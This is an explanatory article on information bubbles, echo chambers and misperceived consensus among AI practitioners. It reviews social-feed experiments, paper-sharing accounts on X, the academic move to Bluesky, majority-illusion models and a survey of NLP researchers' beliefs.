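# Information bubbles and echo chambers among AI practitioners, and how they affect beliefs about AI progress

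## What information bubbles and echo chambers are

An information bubble is a network of people and sources that lacks voices its members need to hear to judge a question well. An echo chamber is a community whose members hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them. Most writing on both is about politics and the news, but they also matter for artificial intelligence (AI), because AI practitioners can't personally test every model, read every paper and visit every workplace, and so take most of their beliefs about the field from other people. Practitioners here means the researchers and engineers who build AI systems, and the specialists in AI safety, policy and forecasting who study them.

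On Monday, an engineer who trains language models at a large AI company might scroll through a social feed sorted by her past clicks, where a post by a labour economist she has never clicked on sits far down the page. She skims the day's preprints (papers posted online before peer review), opens the four that colleagues have already linked to, and skips a negative result with a dull title. Her work chat carries test scores for a model the company hasn't released, and no outsider can tell her if the test is flawed. She eats lunch with her own team. On the train she plays a podcast whose host invites guests he finds exciting, which excludes most people who would say that little has changed at their office. On Friday she goes to an invitation-only meeting about the future of AI, where the organisers chose the guests from people they knew.

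Nobody lied to her that week, but she could have missed something at every step, and she may well have missed the same things each time. The economist she never clicked on, for example, may also have been missing from the lunch table and the guest list.

### Bubbles and how they form

Many philosophers now take their terms from C. Thi Nguyen. In *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, Nguyen (2018) defines an epistemic (knowledge-related) bubble as a social structure with "inadequate coverage through a process of exclusion by omission." Coverage is a property of the whole network, so a network of reliable people can still lack it. Nguyen imagines intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics who would keep a friend informed about everything new in the New York art world but leave him unaware of his country's slide into fascism. Similarly, every message in a group chat of excellent engineers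 who all work on coding models might be accurate, yet its members might have no idea how nurses use AI.

People partly create their own information bubbles. Selective exposure means choosing, or being given, sources that agree with what one already believes. An engineer who expects AI to match people at most intellectual work within a few years might follow forecasters who expect the same, while a linguist who thinks language models are overrated might subscribe to newsletters about their failures. Homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, can also narrow their sources, even when they aren't thinking about information. Nguyen writes that friends "make for good parties, but poor information networks". For example, a safety researcher may pick her housemates because she likes them, find that they all work in AI safety, and then get her AI news from them.

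Other people and their software also filter what a person sees. The writer Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" for the case where software selects what each user sees. Two researchers might type the same question about AI and programmers' productivity into a search engine and get different articles based on their histories. Nguyen worries most that such filters are hidden, because users can't correct for a filter they can't see. It is unclear how much filtering actually happens. *Echo Chambers*, Napolitano's survey of the philosophical debate, cites research on political news that found people saw a fair mix of sources, but the feeds of AI researchers need to be measured separately.

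A bubble also distorts confidence. If the engineer chose her circle partly because its members share her expectations, their agreement is weak evidence that those expectations are right, though it rarely seems weak to people inside the bubble.

### Echo chambers and the test that separates them from bubbles

Nguyen defines an echo chamber as a community with "a significant disparity in trust between members and non-members". Members see outsiders as dishonest, incompetent or otherwise unreliable, and give each other unusually high credit. They must broadly share certain core beliefs, including the reasons for distrusting outsiders. Outside information can reach members freely, but they discount it because they distrust its sources.

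Nguyen adds a mechanism that he finds in every plausible real case he knows, though his definition does not require it. Leaders warn members in advance what outsiders will say. For example, a circle that regards AI as mostly hype might tell newcomers that the companies will announce a breakthrough before each round of fundraising. When an announcement comes, members discount it because it fits the warning, and they trust the person who warned them a little more, all without looking at the result. A circle that expects rapid progress can do the same by telling newcomers that professors will always find an excuse to belittle the latest model.

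This difference can be tested by showing someone the evidence they are missing. Doing so bursts a bubble, because its members had no prior reason to dismiss that evidence. Members of an echo chamber already have an explanation for it, and seeing it may even strengthen their belief. The Cardiff University blog post *Am I in an echo chamber?* (2018) turns this test into advice for readers who suspect they are in one or the other. It suggests turning off personalisation, following sources from other camps for a while, and checking whether new facts and arguments keep changing your mind. If they do, you were in a bubble and have begun to leave it. Members of an echo chamber would learn little this way, since they already know the other side's arguments.

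Suppose a colleague shows a current AI system to an academic who last tried a chatbot two years ago, using a problem from the academic's own work. If the academic is astonished and revises his view, he was in a bubble. If he replies that he expected a stunt like this and that the company must have trained the system on that very problem, he looks like a member of an echo chamber. But he might be right about the training data. Nguyen's test can show that someone has an explanation ready, but not whether the explanation is any good. To check that, the academic can be invited to write a new problem that no company could have seen. If he refuses, or finds a new excuse after each success, that is much better evidence that he is in an echo chamber than his first reply was.

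The empirical support for the test is also narrower than its popularity suggests. Nguyen relies on a study by Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella of conservative American media, which found that Rush Limbaugh's radio audience kept their beliefs despite frequent contact with opposing views. That audience is very different from AI practitioners. Later research has often overlooked trust. In *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs*, Bouwknegt gives the example of a study of vaccine arguments on Twitter that reported "echo chambers" after finding two groups of users who rarely interacted. This finding doesn't show how either group would receive the other's evidence. Similarly, a map of who follows whom in AI can reveal a bubble, but identifying an echo chamber requires evidence about whom people believe. Whether AI's rival camps distrust each other in this way is an empirical question.

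### Three hard cases

When a laboratory team works on an unreleased model and may not discuss it, outsiders are in a bubble about what that model can do, because they lack a relevant source. This fits Nguyen's definition, which counts control of information by others among the causes. His test cannot be applied to these outsiders, because nobody may show them the evidence. The team also has a gap, since no independent critic can check its results for mistakes. Whether the team is an echo chamber as well depends on how its members use the thought "they haven't seen what we've seen". The team may have real knowledge that outsiders lack, so the thought is a fair answer to a stranger's guess about the model's test scores, but it is a poor answer to a hospital manager who explains why her hospital takes four years to buy software.

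Researchers in any well-known field hear from strangers who claim to have solved it, and AI researchers hear from people who say they have built a conscious machine at home. Ignoring these people means systematically distrusting outsiders, but it is sensible. The Cardiff University post describes medical researchers who trust people with positions at the right institutions and papers in the right journals, and ignore almost everyone else, because listening to every quack would take up all their working time. People in a healthy field differ from those in an echo chamber because they try to dismiss others for being unreliable, rather than for being outsiders.

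Members of an echo chamber can learn reasons for distrusting outsiders that look exactly like judgements of reliability, such as that the outside world is so full of propaganda that the only prudent course is to ignore it. To them, this distrust feels the same as distrust based on outsiders' actual reliability. It is more useful to check whether the group ever considers outside work that proves reliable. If a stranger's code runs and others reproduce the result, but people in the field still refuse to look at it, their distrust no longer tracks reliability. This check is harder to apply in AI than in medicine, because so much important AI work appears in preprints and company announcements that no journal has screened.

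The last case is a group that hears every objection, but only in its weakest form. *There is no fresh air* (Carey and Ventham, 2025) describes someone who learns the arguments against her political party from an article by a fellow supporter, written to help supporters rebut them. She knows that the objections exist but has never met anyone who believes them. In AI, a company reading group may know sceptics only through their worst failed predictions, and a sceptical seminar may know the case for rapid progress only through a chief executive's most excited interview. Nguyen's terms can cover this case if they are applied with some care. Bad coverage can leave out arguments as well as people, so a member who has met only the caricature is in a bubble about the argument even if she can name everyone who makes it. If the caricature also teaches her that only fools or salesmen hold the view,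 the group has moved towards an echo chamber. A conversation with a capable opponent would show whether she had only missed the argument or had also learned to distrust the people who make it.

### Objections to Nguyen's account

Elzinga (2020), in *Echo Chambers and Audio Signal Processing*, thinks Nguyen defines echo chambers by the wrong feature. Excluding voices and distrusting outsiders both help sustain an echo chamber, he argues, but its defining feature is that beliefs return to their holders through the network and grow stronger on the way. For example, an AI engineer may read a colleague's hunch in the work chat on Tuesday, then hear it on a podcast and again from a stranger at Friday's meeting. The hunch may sound more solid each time, without anyone being distrusted. Elzinga's account also doesn't imply, as Nguyen's does, that most earlier writers misunderstood their own subject.

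Writers also disagree about whether an echo chamber has to be enclosed. Jamieson and Cappella describe it as a bounded, enclosed media space, and the philosopher Jennifer Lackey as an enclosed system such as a social network. Nguyen argues that one can exist even where members hear from everyone. Carey and Ventham take the boundary to be a shared core belief, so members may never have met. The looser definitions are more useful for AI, because hardly any AI practitioners are enclosed in a separate media space, and they read the same websites as their opponents.

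Philosophers also disagree about whether echo chambers are a fault at all. In *Echo chambers, fake news, and social epistemology* (2021), Lackey argues that they are not, because what matters is whether people's sources are reliable. Someone who relies on one excellent source will form mostly true beliefs, and adding a bad source for balance makes them worse informed. Van Oosterum (2025), in *Echo chambers and political philosophy*, also defines echo chambers by disparities of trust and finds nothing distinctively wrong with them as ways of acquiring knowledge.

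Carey and Ventham go further and argue that the existing definitions, including Nguyen's, apply to almost every group, even a university chemistry department or the customers of a corner shop. The chemists share core beliefs about science, repeat them daily, and explain a student's rejection of them by saying he has watched too many bad videos. They need these habits to get their work done. Carey and Ventham cite a 1944 American intelligence manual on sabotage, which advised agents to slow an organisation down by reopening decisions made at the last meeting. An AI team would be slowed down in a similar way if it had to re-argue the value of neural networks before every experiment.

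The corner shop is a weak example. Its customers believe that money buys goods, and one of them may laugh at a man who denies it, but they don't share a belief that people who shop elsewhere are unreliable, and Nguyen's definition requires something like that. The chemistry department is much harder to dismiss, because it has the structure Nguyen describes and is no worse for it.

Ranalli and Malcom (2023), however, argue in *What's so bad about echo chambers?* that even an echo chamber full of true beliefs harms its members. They never test their reasons against serious critics, so they cannot explain why the critics are wrong. Someone whose circle is right about rapid AI progress may still be unable to answer a well-prepared sceptic, and may drop a true belief at the first good counterargument. Carey and Ventham reply that a person who leaves one echo chamber is probably still in several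 others, so the realistic choice is which ones to live in. That seems right as practical advice, but it doesn't remove the harm Ranalli and Malcom describe, which is serious in a field where people advise governments.

Nguyen is less convincing when he suggests that echo chambers probably arise, or at least survive, because they serve somebody's power. Begby argues in *From Belief Polarization to Echo Chambers* that they can form without any individual being irrational, and computer simulations also suggest this. Bouwknegt describes a model by Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall in which every simulated agent is honest, runs its own tests and receives everyone else's results, but gives less weight to evidence from agents whose beliefs are further from its own. The population often splits into one group that settles on the truth and another that settles on a falsehood, with neither trusting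 the other. In a related model by Ulrike Hahn and colleagues, agents who all began undecided could end up in the wrong group simply because of their position in the network. Simulated agents are much simpler than people, but most researchers would admit to giving less weight to evidence from people they disagree with, so an echo chamber in AI can form without a cult leader or a public relations department.

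The term "echo chamber" describes how a group's members decide whom to trust. Determining whether their distrust of particular people is justified requires separate evidence.

### Capability, speed and effect

It also matters what the group is supposed to be wrong about. "Believing in AI progress" combines at least three opinions, though people talk about it as one, and different people have the evidence for each.

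Beliefs about AI progress can concern three different things. The first is present capability, meaning which tasks a system can do today and how reliably. Careful testing establishes this, and the people who built the system usually see the results first. The second is the speed of improvement. Estimating it takes comparable measurements over several years and a judgement about whether the causes of past gains will last, so a person can know today's best model thoroughly and still extrapolate badly from it. The third is the effect on society, which depends on what firms buy, what regulators allow and what jobs involve in practice, and skill at training models gives no special insight into these.

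A person's timeline is their estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It mostly reflects how fast they expect AI to progress, but it also depends on how capable they think AI is now and which level they choose. The usual choice is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Definitions of AGI vary enough that two people with the same expectations can give dates years apart.

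A group can be well informed about one of these subjects and in a bubble about another. A laboratory team may be right about what its model can do but badly wrong about how soon accountants will lose their jobs, while an economist may understand why companies adopt new tools slowly but not know what the current tools can do. The engineer learned about capability from test scores that week, but about society only from a podcast and conversation at lunch.

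## What social feeds show to AI researchers

Some of the largest experiments on social feeds took place during American election campaigns, with ordinary voters as subjects. Their results can't be assumed to apply to AI practitioners, but the experiments are still the best place to start, because researchers changed what people saw and then measured what those people thought.

### Experiments on political feeds

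*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used data on every adult American who used Facebook, about 231 million people a month. The researchers worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, which had no power to block their results. A Facebook classifier estimated each user's politics, and the team scored Pages and groups by the politics of their audiences. The median user received 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded friends, Pages and groups, and 14.7% from sources on the other side. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. These figures include non-political posts, such as a like-minded cousin's holiday photographs, and political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

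The team then ran an experiment on 23,377 volunteers from late September to late December 2020. For a random half, Facebook ranked all posts from like-minded sources lower in the feed. Those posts made up 36.2% of what this group saw, compared with 53.7% for the other volunteers, or 92 posts instead of 143 on a typical day. Posts from politically moderate sources filled more than half of the gap, while the share from sources on the opposing side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%.

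After the election, the two halves gave almost the same answers on eight measures, including how extreme their views were, how much they disliked the other party and whether they believed false claims. The results were precise enough to rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. No subgroup seemed susceptible either. The team made 272 comparisons within subgroups, such as people with little political knowledge, and found no significant effect in any.

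Nyhan and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Facebook supplies only a small part of most people's information, and persuasion is hard, especially during a bitter election. Removing like-minded posts may also have less effect than adding them, which the team avoided for ethical reasons. The first reason may not apply to AI researchers. Voters also hear about politics from television and relatives, while a researcher might first see most new AI results on X (formerly Twitter). The three-month experiment also couldn't measure the effects of the years participants had already spent with their old feeds.

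An experiment on X suggests that those earlier years matter. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks of summer 2023 on one of the site's two feeds, chosen at random. The algorithmic feed ranked posts and included some from accounts the user didn't follow, while the chronological feed showed only followed accounts, newest post first. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one were 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Among people already using the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one had no detectable effect. Neither switch changed party loyalty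 or dislike of the other party.

The accounts that people follow may explain this asymmetry. By the end, 11.7% of those who had switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. People who follow an account they found through the algorithm still see its posts after the algorithm is turned off, so turning it off for long-standing users could change nothing, even if it had shaped their views years before. Another possible explanation is that the two groups were different kinds of people. About three-quarters of the participants had started on the algorithmic feed, which was the default, while the others had actively chosen the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't adjust for something like a desire for control.

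They also recorded what each feed contained. Posts in the algorithmic feed had 13,212 likes on average, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, and posts from political activists appeared 27% more often. They did not study posts about AI, but if the algorithm favours popular posts there too, a video of a robot folding laundry will reach far more researchers than a note explaining that a person was controlling the robot.

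Other researchers have kept the algorithm and changed the mix of posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, wrote a browser extension that rearranged X's feed without the company's help. *Science* published the work in November 2025 under a new title. The extension used a language model to find political posts that were hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, then moved them down for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others. After a week, people who saw less hostility felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a 100-degree scale, than people with an unaltered feed, while people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both results were only just statistically significant. About three-quarters of the participants said they had noticed no effect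 on their experience of X, which supports Nguyen's worry about hidden filters.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a similar extension to compare five alternative rankings with the platforms' own on Facebook, Reddit and X together. The experiment included 9,386 people and ran for six months around the 2024 election. On average, the alternatives reduced dislike of the other party by 0.03 standard deviations. They had no detectable effect on what people knew about the news, although one of the five inserted posts from 95 credible news outlets. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so participants who also used their phones still saw the ordinary feeds there, which probably weakened the effect.

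Like-minded feeds are common, but changing them has had small or no measurable effects on the average person's views. Opinions about AI might move more easily. In the X experiment, views on current events shifted while party loyalty did not, and an AI timeline is probably more like a view on current events, since people rarely get their timelines from their parents. But AI researchers know much more about AI than most voters know about foreign policy, which may make them harder to sway.

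### Two accounts that share AI papers

The main machine-learning conferences accept thousands of papers a year, more than anyone can read, so some researchers read only the ones their colleagues link to. On X, a few people choose papers for a very large audience. Weissburg, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, looked for popular accounts that regularly shared new preprints and did not exist mainly to promote their owners' work. They found two, run by AK and Aran Komatsuzaki.

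Their data run from December 2018 to October 2023. In that time AK shared 9,171 papers and Komatsuzaki shared 1,273. Half of these tweets came within a day of the preprint's release and 95% within a week, so the two could rarely have waited for anyone to replicate a result. AK shared 65% of the papers that Komatsuzaki did, which limited the variety a researcher gained by following both.

Weissburg and colleagues tested whether a tweet from either account brought a paper more citations. Famous authors and fashionable topics attract both tweets and citations, so the researchers compared each shared paper with a similar one that neither account had shared. The match had to come from the same conference or journal and the same year, with a similar number of authors and similar citation records for its first and most prominent authors. From the candidates, they chose papers whose titles and abstracts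 were close in meaning, using a language model to convert the text into numbers they could compare. They found matches for about three-quarters of the shared papers.

The papers AK shared had a median of 24 citations, against 14 for their twins. For Komatsuzaki's the medians were 31 and 12.

The tweets may have brought these papers readers, or the two men may be good at spotting papers that would have done well anyway. Weissburg and colleagues compared the conference review scores of each paper and the one it was matched with, and found no significant difference. This is some evidence that the paired papers were of equal quality, but scores were available for only 939 of 7,222 pairs. Reviewers also don't score everything that attracts citations. A paper might be cited more because it comes with code that anyone can use, or because it comes from a company whose releases make news, and the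 matching didn't account for either.

They then tried to correct for such hidden differences with a method called negative outcome control. The idea is to find a second outcome that has the same hidden causes as citations but that a tweet could not affect. They chose review scores. The estimated effect is

(Y₁ − Y₀) − (N₁ − N₀)

where Y is the share of papers with many citations, N is the share with high review scores, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for shared papers and their twins. Suppose that 60% of shared papers and 41% of twins had above-median citations, a gap of 19 points. If 54% of shared papers and 50% of twins also had above-median review scores, the method would put 4 of the 19 points down to quality and credit the tweet with 15.

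Weissburg and colleagues did find a 19-point gap before the correction, but the other numbers in that example are invented. The gap was 16 points for reaching the top quarter by citations and 9 points for the top tenth. The corrected effects were smaller, but all of them stayed above zero. The correction assumes that the tweets didn't affect reviewers, but some papers may still have been under review when AK or Komatsuzaki shared them, and a reviewer who uses X could have noticed. If this raised the scores, the correction removed part of the real effect. Weissburg and colleagues also cite randomised trials in which tweeting about papers made no significant difference to citations. They think AI may be different because its researchers use X much more and its results go out of date so quickly.

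The team measured citations, not beliefs, and researchers cite papers they disagree with or have barely read. The team also didn't sort the papers by what they imply about AI progress. If the two accounts favoured striking new results over papers showing that an old result doesn't hold up, their followers might overestimate how fast AI is improving. If the accounts shared both kinds in proportion, their followers would still read much the same papers, but wouldn't get a slanted picture. The matched pairs would make this fairly easy to check. Someone could label each paper as reporting a new capability or a limitation, without knowing which paper in each pair the accounts had shared, then compare the totals for shared and unshared papers.

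### The move from X to Bluesky

A feed can also become one-sided because people on one side leave. After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in 2022, many academics opened accounts on Bluesky, a rival that works much like the old Twitter. If critics of AI had moved there while enthusiasts stayed on X, each group's feed would now lack the other's posts.

For *Simple contagion drives population-scale platform migration*, Quelle, Denker and colleagues (2026) searched Bluesky's 16.7 million users for 276,431 academics who had Twitter accounts. By December 2024, 18% had opened a Bluesky account. The rate was 15.7% in engineering and computer science, 26.8% in the social sciences and 31.3% in the arts and humanities. Someone who follows AI through academics on Bluesky may therefore hear relatively more from historians and philosophers, and less from people who build the systems, than they would on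 X.

Of the topics the team examined, posting about AI was among the three strongest predictors of moving to Bluesky. Academics who had posted about AI were 4.7 percentage points more likely to open a Bluesky account than otherwise similar colleagues in the same field. The difference was also 4.7 points for posting about affirmative action, 5.2 for posting about Twitter itself, and 1.7 for posting about cooking, which the team included for comparison.

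The data from Quelle and colleagues can't show whether AI's critics were leaving X. The team searched for keywords such as "AI", "machine learning" and "ChatGPT", and counted anyone with at least one matching post, whatever its tone. A professor who wrote that ChatGPT would transform medicine counted the same as one who wrote that it couldn't do arithmetic. The team refers at one point to "publicly articulated positions" on AI, but it measured only whether someone raised the subject. The academics had sorted themselves by topic, and their opinions of AI could have been split in the same way on both platforms.

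Colleagues tended to move to Bluesky together. An academic was about twice as likely to open an account the day after one of their contacts did, though the effect faded within a week. To separate this influence from homophily, the team compared people who were equally likely to have a contact who moved. They also used a court's suspension of X in Brazil in August 2024, which pushed many Brazilians onto Bluesky for reasons unrelated to their foreign contacts' opinions. Academics elsewhere who followed several Brazilians then became more likely to join. Among people with a contact who had recently moved, the team attributes about 56% of moves to influence and 44% to homophily. A research group could therefore end up on Bluesky because one member went first, even if its members never discussed their views on AI.

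Most academics who joined Bluesky kept their X accounts. By early 2025, 18.6% of them had deleted their X account, compared with 11.5% of those who hadn't joined Bluesky. Among academics who still had an X account, 82% of those who had joined Bluesky were active on X, compared with 69% of those who hadn't. Quelle and colleagues interpret this as heavy X users joining Bluesky as a backup, because they had the most to lose if X got worse. These figures can't show how people divided their time, since someone who posts a few times a month may not read much. The sample also consists mainly of established academics who publish regularly, so it would miss many engineers at AI companies.

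Mentions of scientific papers roughly show where discussion took place. Arroyo-Machado, Robinson-Garcia and Torres-Salinas (2025), in *Are there stars in Bluesky after the return of Donald Trump*, counted the accounts that mentioned 14,497 papers from seven journals between January 2024 and March 2025. X dominated over the whole period, with an average *Nature* paper mentioned by 133 accounts on X and 28 on Bluesky. The balance became much more even from November 2024, after the American election, and two library-science journals got more attention on Bluesky than on X. None of the seven journals specialises in AI, where much of the discussion concerns preprints and company announcements. Computer scientists were slower than most to join Bluesky, so discussion of AI papers may well have stayed on X for longer.

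### Opinions of AI on Bluesky

*Politics and Polarization on Bluesky* (Salloum, Iannucci and colleagues, 2025) examined users' opinions on ten political topics, including AI, using the platform's activity from December 2024 to May 2025. The AI topic had about 170,000 users. A language model labelled each user as for, neutral or against, based on up to ten posts that the user had written or reposted. On AI, 72% were neutral, 27% were on one side and 2% were on the other. The two sides were also less isolated from each other than on most of the heated topics. On an index where a score near 1 means that people repost almost only their own side, AI scored 0.59 and the Israel–Palestine conflict scored 0.95.

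Salloum and colleagues reasonably describe this as low polarisation, but that doesn't mean users see a balanced debate. Among people who took a side, one side outnumbered the other by more than ten to one. Salloum and colleagues don't state which side was larger, but it was probably the critics, since one cluster of posts was about "AI Concerns and Backlash". An AI researcher who joined Bluesky to hear from both camps might find many neutral posts, a fair number of critical ones and hardly any enthusiastic ones.

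When the team's software grouped users by whom they repost instead of by what they think, it found two groups in the AI discussion, with an average separation score of 0.94, the highest of any topic. Most people in both groups were neutral, 93% in one and at least 70% in the other, so these don't look like opposing camps. For example, one group might repost research while the other reposts news about artists and copyright. That would make them epistemic bubbles, but the repost data doesn't show whether either group distrusts the other.

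The team only spot-checked the labels, and found that the model had trouble with sarcasm and often labelled a bare headline as neutral. Some of the 72% may therefore have opinions that the model missed. Whether people are for or against AI also reveals little about how fast they expect it to progress. An illustrator who opposes AI because she expects it to take her job within two years would get the same label as a critic who opposes it because he thinks it will never work properly.

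Salloum and colleagues suggest that whole platforms may be turning into like-minded communities, so that people with different politics no longer meet. To test this among AI researchers, someone would have to label users on X in the same way and then identify the researchers on each platform, who are a small share of its users.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varied AI researchers' feeds and measured how their forecasts changed. The election experiments changed people's feeds but surveyed them about politics, and the studies of papers and platforms observed academics without changing what they saw.

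The tools for such an experiment exist. Researchers could install an extension like Piccardi's in the browsers of consenting AI researchers and, for a random half, add posts that are scarce in their usual feeds. An engineer who follows mostly model developers might see more from economists and from people who test products in hospitals, while a sceptical linguist might see more test results from new models. Everyone would make forecasts before and after, answering separate questions about capability, speed and effect on society. The X experiment suggests also recording whom participants start to follow, and adding new material instead of only removing the old.

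Finding enough participants would be hard. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.12 standard deviations at the 5% significance level, a simple comparison needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.12² people in each group, or roughly 1,090. If participants' earlier forecasts had a correlation of 0.8 with their later ones, adjusting for the earlier forecasts would multiply that number by 1 − 0.8², reducing it to about 390. Some of the questions should also have answers within a few months, such as the best score on a named test by a given date, so that the researchers could check whether a new feed had made forecasts more accurate as well as whether it had changed them.

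## Wrong beliefs about what the field believes

Social media feeds, lunches and conferences also give researchers an impression of what their colleagues think. An engineer who sees ten posts predicting AGI within three years may conclude that most of her field expects it, even if the same few dozen people write such posts every day. Misperceived consensus is a gap between what members of a field believe and what they think their colleagues believe. Survey teams can measure it by asking people for their own opinion and then for a guess at their colleagues' opinions.

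### How people misjudge their colleagues

False consensus means overestimating how many people agree with you. A researcher who expects language models to do most office work soon may assume that her colleagues do too, because her reasons seem obvious to her. Her contacts can also mislead her. *Fitting In and Breaking Up* (2019), a mathematical study of how opinions spread, describes a small cluster of people who share a minority opinion and mostly know each other, so to them it looks like the majority opinion.

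Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately doubt something that they think the others accept. For example, ten researchers might all doubt a company's plan but stay quiet in a meeting because nobody else objects, each taking the others' silence for support. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) simulated this with AI agents built on language models, in groups where 80% of the agents privately opposed a policy. After a discussion in which agents mostly went along with the policy, the dissenting agents estimated private opposition at 66%, 49% or 42% on average, depending on the model. People may be better or worse than these agents at telling when agreement is only polite.

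A majority illusion occurs when a rare opinion or habit looks common to many people because of who their contacts are, and it can arise even if everyone is candid. The term comes from *The Majority Illusion in Social Networks* (Lerman, Yan and Wu, 2015). Suppose a field has ten researchers, and only two of them, Ada and Ben, expect AGI within five years. Ada and Ben are well known and talk with everyone, including each other. The other eight form four pairs, so each of them talks only with Ada, Ben and one partner.

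Two of the ten people, or 20%, hold the opinion. But each of the eight ordinary researchers finds it in two of their three contacts, or 67%, so all eight see a majority for it. Ada and Ben aren't misled, since each of them talks with eight people who disagree.

Now suppose that Cleo and Dan, one of the pairs, hold the opinion and Ada and Ben doubt it. The opinion's true share is still 20%. Cleo and Dan each have 1 contact out of 3 who holds it, Ada and Ben each have 2 out of 9, and the other six have none. Everyone has the same contacts as before, but nobody sees a majority who hold the opinion.

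More contacts would help. If only Ada and Ben hold the opinion, and an ordinary researcher talks with them and *k* other colleagues, the share of her contacts who hold it is 2 ÷ (*k* + 2), or 67% with one other colleague, 50% with two and 40% with three.

The effect can be much larger in bigger networks. Lerman and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 people in which a few had very many contacts, and gave a trait to 5% of the people. In the most unequal networks, 60–80% of people could see the trait in most of their contacts. The illusion was stronger when better-connected people had the trait, and when they were mostly linked to poorly connected people instead of each other. It was weaker in a real network of physics coauthors, where well-connected physicists tended to work with one another. *Strong Friendship Paradox in Social Networks* (2024) gives an example from a real karate club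 with 34 members. If eight particular members held an unpopular belief, 24 of the other 26 would find it in at least half of their friends. The researchers chose who had the trait in both studies, so the results show how far people in a network could be misled, but not whether they were.

*Majority Illusions in Large Random Networks* (Venema-Los, Christoff and colleagues, 2026) proves that the chance of such illusions falls toward zero as a random network grows, if opinions are also random. If opinions depend on how many contacts people have, the illusions can become almost certain. For AI, it therefore matters whether people with large audiences expect faster progress than everyone else. This seems likely for senior staff at the large companies, but some of AI's critics have large audiences too. On X, people also follow accounts that don't follow them back, so someone with half a million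 followers may lack the accurate view that Ada had.

### The NLP Community Metasurvey

The most detailed evidence on AI researchers is now several years old. For *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds software to handle human language, in May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT came out. They targeted the 6,323 people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years, and 327 of them, about 5%, completed the survey.

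Respondents said whether they agreed, weakly agreed, weakly disagreed or disagreed with 32 statements. They then predicted what share of the target group would agree or weakly agree, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. The team counted each band as its midpoint, so a guess of 40–60% became 50%.

The widest gap concerned scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. The statement was that scaling up existing techniques with resources that could exist this century would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP. On average, respondents predicted that 47% would agree, but 17% did. The table shows this and eight other results.

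| Statement, shortened | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling existing techniques could solve practically any important problem | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should draw more on fields such as cognitive science | 53% | 82% |
| NLP focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) | 65% | 88% |
| Better data and accuracy could solve the main ethical problems | 47% | 25% |
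| Some important problems will require structures from linguistic theory | 38% | 50% |
| AGI should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps towards AGI | 57% | 57% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 49% | 51% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century | 37% | 36% |

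The team left "AGI" and "understand" undefined and told respondents to use the definitions they thought the field should use. Respondents knew that their colleagues were divided on these questions, but didn't realize how few believed in scaling alone.

False consensus can't explain the gap on scaling. Most respondents rejected the statement, so if they had overestimated how many others shared their view, they would have predicted too little support for it. Pluralistic ignorance is a closer match, although the average respondent expected an even split rather than a majority in favour. A majority illusion would also fit if the best-connected researchers were unusually keen on scaling, but the survey can't confirm this because it didn't record who knew whom. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling didn't reflect the field's views.

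Another possible explanation is that many respondents didn't know the answer. The guesses about scaling varied widely, and someone with no idea would probably choose the middle band. If enough people did so, the average would be close to 50% whatever the truth was. This would also make people look well informed about questions that did split the field in half, like the one about understanding language. But it doesn't explain why they were right about catastrophe, where the true figure was 36%, or why their average guess about linguistic theory was 12 points too low when the field was evenly split. Respondents seem to have had a real but partly wrong picture of the field, in which it cared less about linguistics than it actually did.

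More confident respondents did not make more accurate predictions. The 5% who were completely confident, about 16 people, had the largest average error, at 20.9 percentage points. Those who were only slightly confident had the smallest, at 18.5 points, and were the only group that differed significantly from the completely confident. Going by the published results, someone who chose the middle band for all 32 statements would have had an average error of about 17 points, smaller than that of any of these groups. The respondents' average predictions were off by only about 12 points, because individual errors partly cancelled out.

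### How the sample could have shaped the result

The respondents were not a random sample of the field. Among them, 37% heard about the survey through Twitter, and about three-quarters at least followed NLP there. More than half (58%) lived in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the field's main association, and few researchers in Asia responded. Most (73%) worked in academia, and 22% worked in industry.

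The shortage of industry researchers could exaggerate the gap on scaling. In the published version, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2023) note that respondents may have pictured more industry colleagues than took part. But if half the field worked in industry and 17% of academics agreed with the statement, overall agreement would reach 47% only if 77% of industry researchers agreed, which is hard to believe for such a strong claim.

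On other questions the mix of respondents matters more. Respondents predicted that 61% would say private firms have too much influence, and 77% did, but agreement was 82% among academics and only 58% among industry researchers. If the two groups were equally large, overall agreement would be 70%, and the gap between prediction and result would shrink from 16 points to 9. The gap on drawing from other fields appears even among industry researchers, 68% of whom agreed, well above the 53% predicted.

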